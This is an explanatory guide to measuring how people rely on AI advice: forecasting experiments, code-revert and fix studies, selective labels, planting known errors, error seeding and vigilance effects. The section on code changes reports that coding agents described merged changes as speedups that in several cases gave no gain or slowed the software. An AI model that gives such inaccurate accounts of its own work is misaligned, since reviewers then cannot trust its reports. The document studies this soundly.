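q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating doesn't help on average. It can help if only the top forecaster wins a prize, because extreme guesses have a better chance of coming first. Researchers should therefore be careful about offering such prizes.

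The average improvement from first to final answer shows whether the advice helped, but not whether people could tell good advice from bad. To measure that, a researcher can split the questions by whether the AI's answer or the person's first answer was closer to the outcome, then calculate the weight of advice in each group. The analyst moved 30 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.75. If the analyst's average weight is 0.75 in both groups, the analyst is following good and bad advice equally. Someone who could tell the two apart would have a high weight when the AI was closer and a low one when it wasn't.

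### Experiments on forecasting with AI

In an early experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, including how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December 2023 and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. They collected the answers on 21 November, more than five weeks before the outcomes.

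Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

Because the answers were numbers, the researchers used the absolute error instead of the Brier score, and rescaled it so that they could average it across questions. As with the Brier score, lower values are better.

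| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |

On all six questions, the good assistant reduced error by 24% and the biased one by 28%. The biased assistant's lead comes largely from one question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Some participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price. Those with the biased assistant tended to give much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers removed it only after seeing the data, which makes the second comparison weaker evidence. But the first ranking is also hard to trust, because it depends on one confusing question.

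The experiment also can't show how people relied on the AI, because the researchers didn't record people's answers before the advice. On the migration question, the biased assistant's forecast was 471% too high when the researchers asked it directly. Yet the people who used it had about the same average error as the control group, 0.68 against 0.71. Many of them may have rejected the assistant's forecast, or they may have never asked for its forecast. The control group also had a chatbot, so the gains are not relative to working without AI.

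In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) used yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The pilot study had 78 participants in 26 teams of three, 14 of which could use an AI model. Each team received ten questions at random from a pool of 30, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members discussed the questions but entered their own probabilities. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

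| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 0.035 |

The AI users averaged about 0.136, barely better than the people without AI. One group of AI users nearly matched the market, but another would have done better by answering 50% every time.

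Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working, so the results don't establish that people should reason back and forth with the AI. The nine people who did so also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and may have been better forecasters anyway. The labels are also a rough guide to reliance. People labelled as adopting the AI's answers had almost twice the error of the AI models alone, so they can't simply have copied good answers. Recording first answers would have shown how much each person changed their answer. The study also didn't control when people forecast relative to the market's odds, which makes the comparison with Polymarket unreliable, since forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches. Ming plans to control the timing in a larger replication.

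### Why more participants do not replace more questions

AI advice may help a lot on one question and do harm on the next. Suppose its true effect on the Brier score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. Researchers who want to know its average effect on questions of this kind are then sampling questions as well as people. If the questions are independent, the standard error of their estimate is roughly:

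√(τ² ÷ Q + σ² ÷ A)

Here τ is the standard deviation between questions, Q is the number of questions, σ is the noise in one person's result on one question, and A is the total number of answers. Adding participants shrinks only the term containing A. The table uses σ = 0.30 and six questions per person.

| Questions in the study | Participants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.041 |
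| 60 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

With six questions, the standard error can't fall below 0.10 ÷ √6, or 0.041, however many people take part, so the study would struggle to distinguish an average improvement of 0.05 from no improvement. Using sixty questions lowers that limit to 0.013. This needn't mean more work for participants, because each can answer a random handful from the larger pool, as in Ming's study.

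### Research ideas, replications and proofs

In research, somebody often has to do months of work to produce the outcome. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts then reviewed. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where the ideas came from.

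Before people tested the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 out of 10 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas were rated 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. When each idea counts once, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger fall was statistically significant. A laboratory that chose projects using the early ratings would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that disappeared in testing.

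The study assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so people tested weak-looking ideas as well as promising ones. However, the final ratings are opinions, even if experimental results informed them. Of the 66 people who started, only 43 finished, and most of the others dropped out for personal reasons. The work took about 4,400 hours in total. To study reliance this way, researchers would also need to ask people which ideas they would pursue, both before and after showing them an AI's recommendation.

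Using outcomes that somebody else is already producing takes fewer resources. Large replication projects repeat published studies with new data, and researchers can forecast the results before they come out. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had 97 researchers trade on the results of 30 replications that were still unpublished in April 2023. In some markets the researchers traded alongside simple computer programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The final price served as the probability that the finding would replicate.

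The mixed markets had a lower average error than the program-only markets in four of six fields, though the difference in psychology was tiny. The human-only market did much better in psychology, with an average error of 0.378 against 0.523 for the mixed market. With five studies per field, none of these rankings is reliable. In economics, the ranking depends on the measure used. The human-only market predicted four of the five results correctly and the mixed market three, but the mixed market had a slightly lower average error.

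A market price combines everyone's trades, so it can't show how a particular researcher responded to the programs. The two-stage protocol could show this if each researcher gave a probability before and after seeing the programs' estimate. The replication result would still be only a reference answer, because a true finding can fail to replicate by chance.

AI may shorten the wait for an outcome on some research claims. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a system that analysed the data from each of 180 studies five times and compared its conclusions with the published ones. Reanalysing existing data is much faster than collecting new data, but it usually can't show whether a finding would hold in a new sample. An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI whose advice people are judging.

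Mathematics allows a stricter check. Someone can translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program can then verify every step. A study could record whether mathematicians accept an AI's proof when they read it, then score those decisions once the formal version exists. If the program accepts the formal proof, someone would still need to check that the formal statement is the one the mathematicians had in mind.

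Checking a proof by translating it into a formal version can still mislead a study of reliance. Whoever translates the proof may repair a mistake, in which case the theorem is correct but the proof that people accepted was not, so the researchers should keep a list of repairs. If the translation stalls, the proof may be wrong or the work may be tedious. The researchers therefore shouldn't count acceptance of the proof as over-reliance until somebody identifies a false step or a counterexample. Without a formal version, mathematicians have to judge the proof by reading it, as they did in First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems.

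### What later changes to code reveal

Software developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review and then accept by merging it into the project. The code's later history can help show whether the decision to merge was right, and public projects keep a full record of that history.

The clearest warning that a merge was a mistake is a revert, in which developers undo the change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after 26,283 merges. The revert rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for those from the agent Devin. People choose which agent gets which task, so Codex's lower rate may partly reflect easier work. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages developers attach to their changes, which misses cases where someone rewrites the faulty code without calling it a revert.

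Looking for later fixes catches more problems but also produces false alarms. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from AI agents for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, somebody later merged a fix that touched one of the same files. Two people labelled a sample of these, and an AI judge, which the researchers checked against human labels, assessed the rest. Only 4.5% of the merges had a later fix that corrected the original change. In the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for human ones. Half of the fixes came within a week, so a short study can capture many of the problems that developers find in the first month.

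In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written lines, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agent-written lines. The overall count hid this difference because it included changes made for other reasons, such as adding a feature. In projects that merged more work without review, agent code also had more later changes relative to human code. This is consistent with careless acceptance letting mistakes through, although these projects may differ in other ways.

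Such figures depend heavily on the method of analysis. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines in many different ways. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one edit often changes many lines at once, and a single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed the difference, and comparisons within projects showed none. Code from agents working under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code under almost every method.

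A study of reliance should therefore use the pull request as its unit of analysis, since that is what people accept or reject. Before looking at the data, researchers should also decide how long the follow-up will last and define what counts as a corrective change.

Even a perfect record of later changes would miss faults that nobody notices. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had described as making software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Researchers have to test the code themselves to find faults that later changes would not expose.

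### Advice that people reject

Reverts and fixes exist only for work that somebody accepted. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which can't learn whether a borrower repays unless it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

It affects both measures of reliance. Take again the team that merged 90 of an agent's 100 changes. This time nobody knows the agent's overall accuracy, but later fixes reveal that 10 of the 90 were wrong. If w of the 10 rejected changes were also wrong, then:

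Over-reliance = 10 ÷ (10 + w)

Under-reliance = (10 − w) ÷ (90 − w)

Since w could be anything from 0 to 10, over-reliance is between 50% and 100%, and under-reliance between 0% and 11.1%. Waiting longer will not narrow either range.

The researchers also cannot assume that rejected work was bad. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that agents' fixes went unmerged because of timing and the way projects organise their work, as well as failed tests and incomplete work. Of the rejected speed improvements that Qi and colleagues studied, 61% had no stated reason for rejection.

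The best remedy is to test a random sample of the rejected work. Qi and colleagues selected 30 rejected changes that came with a measured improvement and managed to run 23. The improvement held up in six. They treated this as a pilot, running each test only three times and using mostly artificial workloads. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate an under-reliance rate, but the pilot shows that researchers can test a rejected change in a copy of the project without putting it into use. Where a mistake would do little harm, a team could instead accept a small random share of the advice it would normally reject.

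Statistical corrections are a weaker substitute. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for some measures of performance, and gives single estimates under two further assumptions. The first is that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded details, and the second is that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. A reviewer who turns down a change because of something a colleague mentioned would violate the first assumption. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest filling in missing outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. This may help to train an AI, but in a study of reliance it assumes that the reviewers were right, which the study is supposed to test.

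Forecasting mostly avoids the problem, because outcomes such as the price of petrol become known whether or not anyone believed the AI. The problem remains when the decision affects the outcome. If an AI warns that a server will fail and an engineer replaces it, nobody learns whether the warning was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this difficulty for algorithms that advise human decision-makers. Researchers can choose questions whose outcomes participants cannot influence, or act on only a random half of the warnings if the risk is acceptable.

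### Luck

Fok and Weld objected to grading decisions by their outcomes because outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose there really was a 70% chance that petrol would become more expensive in the earlier example. The analyst's final answer of 70% was then as good as possible, and much better than the first answer of 40%, but it would still score worse than the first 30% of the time.

Averaging over many questions makes the analyst's improvement easier to detect. The expected improvement is 0.09, but the result on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so it would take about 38 independent questions like this one for the expected improvement to be twice its standard error. Comparing first and final answers to the same question also helps, because it removes differences in difficulty between questions.

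The questions need to be independent for this to work. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks a US election is evenly balanced but answers every political question as if one side were certain to win. This forecaster will appear to be excellent half the time. Spreading the questions over unrelated topics makes it less likely that one event decides the overall score.

To judge individual decisions, researchers can also record a prediction market's odds when the person answers. The odds give a rough idea of what a well-informed person could have known at the time, and therefore whether the decision was poor or just unlucky.

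### Questions that resolve too late

Some questions will still be open when the study ends, and leaving them out can distort the results. Suppose a study asks whether each of 100 events will happen by 2030, and each has a 20% chance. The AI says 60% for each, while the person sensibly rejects this and says 20%. If the researchers score the answers in 2027, the only settled questions are those where the event has already happened. On these, the AI's average squared error is 0.16 and the person's is 0.64, so the person seems to have ignored good advice. By the end of 2030, when every question is settled, the AI's error should be about 0.32 and the person's about 0.16.

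Paleka and colleagues found this problem in two forecasting benchmarks. At least 3.8% of the questions in one and at least 10% in the other had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can be confirmed by the time of scoring. In the example, the researchers should have asked whether each event would happen by the end of 2026. They should also report how many questions never resolved and why.

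This rule excludes questions about the distant future, which may be what the researchers care about most. They can instead ask about nearer events related to the same subject, or use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

### Models that are out of date

By the time the outcomes are known, people may no longer use the AI that was studied. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a model from November 2023, and a 2026 paper by Chakravorti and colleagues reports what participants did three years earlier. Kraishan's data on coding agents end in July 2025, more than a year before publication.

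Researchers can't simply give the old questions to a new model, because it may have learned the answers in training. Using only events after the developer's stated knowledge cut-off doesn't reliably prevent this. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was later, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. It might have guessed, but they advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off or using only events after the model's release.

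A better solution is to run the study in short rounds, with new questions and the current model each time. If the protocol stays the same and some participants return, researchers can see whether people adjust as the AI improves. They should report the AI's accuracy on the questions in each round alongside the reliance scores. A reader whose staff use a newer model can then at least judge how similar the advice in the study was to the advice their staff receive.

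## Planting known errors in AI output

When the outcome won't be known in time, researchers can create part of the answer key by planting errors in AI output they believe is correct. They know where each error is, so they can score every decision the same day.

Planting errors works even for output with no single right answer, such as a report or a program, because the researchers only need to be sure that the altered part is wrong. But planted errors are artificial, so someone who catches them may still miss natural errors, the mistakes an AI makes by itself.

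### The procedure

1. Choose AI output that has passed a thorough check.
2. Collect natural errors that the same AI made on similar tasks, and sort them by type.
3. Insert an error of one of these types, and change nothing else except what follows from it.
4. Write down what is wrong and why, and have someone else confirm it.
5. Keep some outputs unaltered.
6. Decide what share of the outputs will contain an error, and show them in random order.
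7. Ask people to accept or reject each output, with a reason for every rejection.
8. Tell participants afterwards which outputs contained planted errors and what the errors were.

One person's approval is not enough to make an answer safe starting material for planting errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless and ran them past an AI model trained at OpenAI to criticise other models' answers. When the critic reported a problem, people who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a criticism to read, a second reviewer lowered the rating that far only 6% of the time.

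The third step is to make the rest of the output consistent with the error. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans for writing tasks and made sure the draft following each plan contained the same error. If the draft had contradicted the plan, participants could have noticed the mismatch without understanding what was wrong.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends altering exactly one fact when planting an error. In a pilot with chemistry laboratory results, three of the five altered cases broke this rule. One of them also contained a new statement about the sample's purity. If a reviewer objects to a case like that, the result is hard to interpret because the researcher can't be certain which change prompted the objection.

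Confirming that a planted error is really an error protects participants from unfair scores. If the planted change is harmless, everyone who accepted it was right, but researchers will count them as over-reliant. For code, researchers can write a test that the original passes and the altered version fails. For a research report, an expert in the subject usually needs to confirm the error.

People's reasons for rejecting an output matter because they can reject a faulty one without finding the fault, as when someone turns down a buggy program because they dislike its layout. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend measuring suspicion, checking and reliance separately, and recording whether a check succeeded. A reviewer can also find an error but fail to repair it. In Lavinda's pilot, which tested ChatGPT as the reviewer, the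 model eventually identified an experiment's scale as impossible but still gave a wrong conclusion for the corrected scale.

### Why some outputs must stay unaltered

Suppose three people each review 40 outputs, 20 of which contain a planted error.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% |
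| Guesses | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20% | 10% |

If the study had used only the 20 faulty outputs, the person who rejects everything would have scored perfectly. But this person also rejects the unaltered outputs, which shows that they can't tell good work from bad.

The best controls are matched pairs, in which each output has an altered and an unaltered version and each participant sees only one of them. If people reject the unaltered version of a report 30% of the time and the altered version 35% of the time, the planted error raised the rejection rate by only 5 percentage points. If the two versions were different reports, the subject or the writing could also explain the difference.

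An unaltered output used as a control can still contain natural errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran 12 AI reviewing systems on research papers with planted errors and on the original papers. One system reported 106 problems in the 15 original astrophysics papers, and the AI models and software that judged these reports classed only 3 as clearly false and the rest as genuine or debatable. In a study of people, a participant who rejected one of those papers for a genuine flaw would wrongly appear under-reliant. Researchers should therefore read the reasons people give for rejecting controls, and correct the answer key when a reason is valid.

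### Experiments with people

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a "silent" defect that the automatic checks missed, and in the remaining two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

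Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and handed in faulty code for the other 43 (61%). In 34 of those 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

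The measured rate of over-reliance depended heavily on the choice of errors. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in a billing task but only 8% in another task. The researchers would have measured over-reliance at 25% if they had used only the first task and 92% if they had used only the second. A single over-reliance rate from a planted-error study therefore means little without a description of the errors. Researchers can make the rate more informative by using many errors and reporting results for each type.

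Ghosh and colleagues worked with longer output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans each contained one error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use and commented on it, and the researchers checked whether the comments identified the error.

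Before giving their final judgement, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. But no group differed significantly from the one that answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question reduces over-reliance. Under-reliance on the two unaltered plans did not differ significantly between groups.

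The paper's more detailed statistical model adds to the doubt. It reverses the order of the four groups, making the assumptions group the least accurate, and reverses the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors, possibly because the researchers coded accuracy the wrong way round in the model. Until someone settles this, the experiment is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence for the questions.

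Ghosh and colleagues did not use the two-stage protocol, because writing a 500-word report alone before seeing the AI's version would have taken participants far too long. This problem is common with long outputs. Without a first answer, researchers can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance from the final decisions, but not RAIR or RSR.

Researchers can also plant errors to study how people respond to an AI's track record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

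| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid only slightly less after seeing more errors. Between the first row and the last, the expected reward falls by 20 cents and the average bid by 6. This isn't clear evidence of poor judgement, because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could write them well. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

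The bids measure how willing people are to use a tool, but not whether they would recognise a wrong diagram, because participants never had to accept or reject one.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues made an early comparison of planted and natural errors in AI-written code. They needed code with known bugs to train and test AI critics, which they intended as a way to oversee AI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to explain each one as if they had found it in a review. They also gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

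The researchers compared these bugs with natural ones that reviewers had already found in ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, partly because the contractors made them difficult on purpose and the natural set left out every bug that reviewers had missed. The comparison therefore can't establish whether inserted bugs are harder to find than natural bugs in general. The researchers listed the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a limitation.

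Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set was so obvious that the systems found almost all of them. Litvak made later versions harder by deleting information as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

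The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so they missed partly different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure, and no system pointed out that either was missing.

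*From Process to Evidence* (2026) uses legal documents written with AI to explain why omissions are so hard to catch. A lawyer can check whether a citation is invented by looking it up. But if the document leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find it only by repeating the research. A study that plants only false statements may therefore greatly overestimate how well people would catch an AI's mistakes overall.

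Litvak did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few may not be errors. The test also didn't measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 planted errors made 512 comments in total, and nobody has established how many of the others were correct.

Zubeldia and colleagues filled the second gap with their unaltered copies. They also planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between a figure in the abstract and the same figure in the text, a clear one was two swapped digits, and a blatant one was percentages that added up to more than 100. Each altered copy had only three or four errors, which is closer to what a real paper might contain than Litvak's ten.

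The systems generally caught a larger share of the more severe errors. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the two weakest caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones. Detection rates also varied by type of error. On the astrophysics papers, one of the strongest systems caught about 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of errors in how a paper described the work it cited.

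If a study reports results by error severity, a manager whose AI tool makes mostly subtle mistakes can use the figure for subtle mistakes instead of an average that depends on how many blatant ones the researchers planted.

Both sets of tests measured software, and nobody in them had to decide whether to trust an AI's work, so they are not evidence about human reliance. They are useful here for designing studies of people, because they show which planted errors are too obvious to include and which types researchers might forget.

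### Error seeding

Software testers have a related technique called error seeding, which uses planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a piece of work contains. Suppose an AI has written a long program, and the researchers plant 20 errors in it. Reviewers find 12 of the 20, along with 9 natural errors. They found 60% of the planted errors, so if they also found 60% of the natural ones, there must have been 15:

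Estimated natural errors = 9 × (20 ÷ 12) = 15

Six natural errors would then remain in the program.

The calculation assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If there are N natural errors, and reviewers find a share q of them and a share p of the planted ones, the estimate will be about N × q ÷ p. The estimate is too high when planted errors are harder to find than natural ones, and too low when they are easier. All three programs in the next table would produce the same estimate of 15.

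| Share of planted errors found | Share of natural errors found | Natural errors found | Actual number of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 9 | 15 |
| 60% | 30% | 9 | 30 |

If the planted errors resembled those of McAleese and colleagues and most natural errors were easy to spot, we would expect the result in the first row, where the estimate is 50% too high. In the last row, the researchers planted obvious errors while the AI's own were subtle, so 21 natural errors remain instead of the 6 the method predicts.

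With only 20 planted errors, chance alone gives a detection rate of 60% a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the estimated number of natural errors could reasonably be anywhere from about 11 to 23, even if planted and natural errors are equally hard to find.

Error seeding also can't show how much people over-rely on natural errors, because it assumes that they miss natural and planted errors at the same rate. The reviewers missed 8 of the 20 planted errors, or 40%, so the estimate for natural errors is also 40%, or 6 of 15. The method does provide an estimate of the AI's accuracy, which researchers can use to calculate the limits on over-reliance described earlier when they have no better source.

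Planting each type of error separately makes the assumption more plausible. For example, ten of the planted errors could be wrong statements and ten could be omissions.

| Type of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 10 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Omissions | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

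The total, about 17, is close to the earlier estimate of 15, but the researchers now know that most of the hidden errors are probably omissions. Litvak suggests a similar correction for working out which errors are common in published papers. If AI reviewers catch only 10% of some type, there are probably about ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers report. Litvak adds that the correction fails for types that no reviewer can catch. If reviewers find none of the planted omissions, the formula divides by zero, and nobody can tell whether the work has no natural omissions or hundreds.

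### How the frequency of errors affects vigilance

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and much of the evidence comes from airport baggage screening, where almost no bag contains a weapon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained security officers and radiologists also show the effect.

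Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain it using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say that something is wrong. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that a person rejects and F the share of correct outputs that they reject. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, then:

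Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means the person needs more evidence before rejecting anything. Earlier research found that making errors rarer mainly raises c and barely changes d′. The table shows an example reviewer whose ability stays the same.

| Errors in the study | d′ | c | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
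|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2.0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Rare | 2.0 | 0.8 | 42% | 4% |

A study in which half the outputs are wrong would measure this person's over-reliance at 16%, but the same person would accept 42% of the wrong outputs in a job where errors are rare.

The higher criterion can be sensible. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the first row corresponds to catching about 8 errors and rejecting about 158 correct outputs, while the second corresponds to catching about 6 and rejecting about 36. The better choice depends on how much harm an error does and how much time a false alarm wastes.

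*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data for AI systems. In one experiment, individuals missed over half of the targets when only 10% of the items contained one, and combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate further.

The studies of AI reliance used far higher error rates than most people meet at work. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, three in five plans contained an error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the agent's first attempt contained an error in two-thirds of the tasks. Participants may therefore have been more alert than usual, but how much more is uncertain, because searching an X-ray image for a knife is not much like reading a program.

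Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. This feedback teaches people how rare targets are. People reviewing AI output at work seldom get feedback so quickly, so researchers should usually wait until the end of the study to give it.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of the increase, but participants had also learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

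Noticing an obvious failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades.

Planting errors can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Airports use a similar method to change baggage screeners' behaviour deliberately. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The system makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

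Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches and raised hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit was mostly limited to the letter that appeared more often in the extra searches. The researchers concluded that the extra searches worked by making a target seem more common, not by giving feedback.

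If the same is true of AI output, planting calculation errors in it would make reviewers better at catching calculation errors but not omissions. The planted errors might also make them more suspicious in general. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier study increased false alarms as well as detections.

Keeping errors rare makes a study more realistic but much larger. To measure over-reliance to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 decisions on faulty outputs. That takes 192 decisions in total if half the outputs are faulty, and 1,920 if 5% are. They need more if each person makes several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. A reasonable compromise is to show one group outputs with a high error rate and a smaller group outputs with a realistic one. If the two groups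 over-rely at similar rates, researchers can be more confident that the main results apply to ordinary work.

### Deceiving participants

Participants can't know in advance which outputs contain planted errors, and telling them that some do may make them more careful. If researchers don't tell them, they consent without knowing an important fact about the study.

Telling participants that the AI's output may contain mistakes is honest and probably does little damage to the results. Blanchard and colleagues report that such general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial they reviewed, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice. Telling participants that the researchers have planted errors could have a stronger effect, because participants then know they are being tested. Researchers who are unsure can add this disclosure for a random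 half of the participants and compare the results.

Deception needs an independent ethics review, informed consent and an explanation afterwards. Anthis and colleagues had ethics approval and explained their study to participants at the end. The explanation should list each planted error with its correction, because participants may otherwise remember a false statement as true. A vague warning is unlikely to be enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

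When researchers test people during their real work, a planted error may also remain in the finished product. A reviewer might approve a program with a planted security fault, and the company might release it. Researchers should work on a copy of the project or automatically block altered code from going into use, and they should list every change so that they can remove it. The airport system avoids the problem because it alters only the image on the screen, not the bag.

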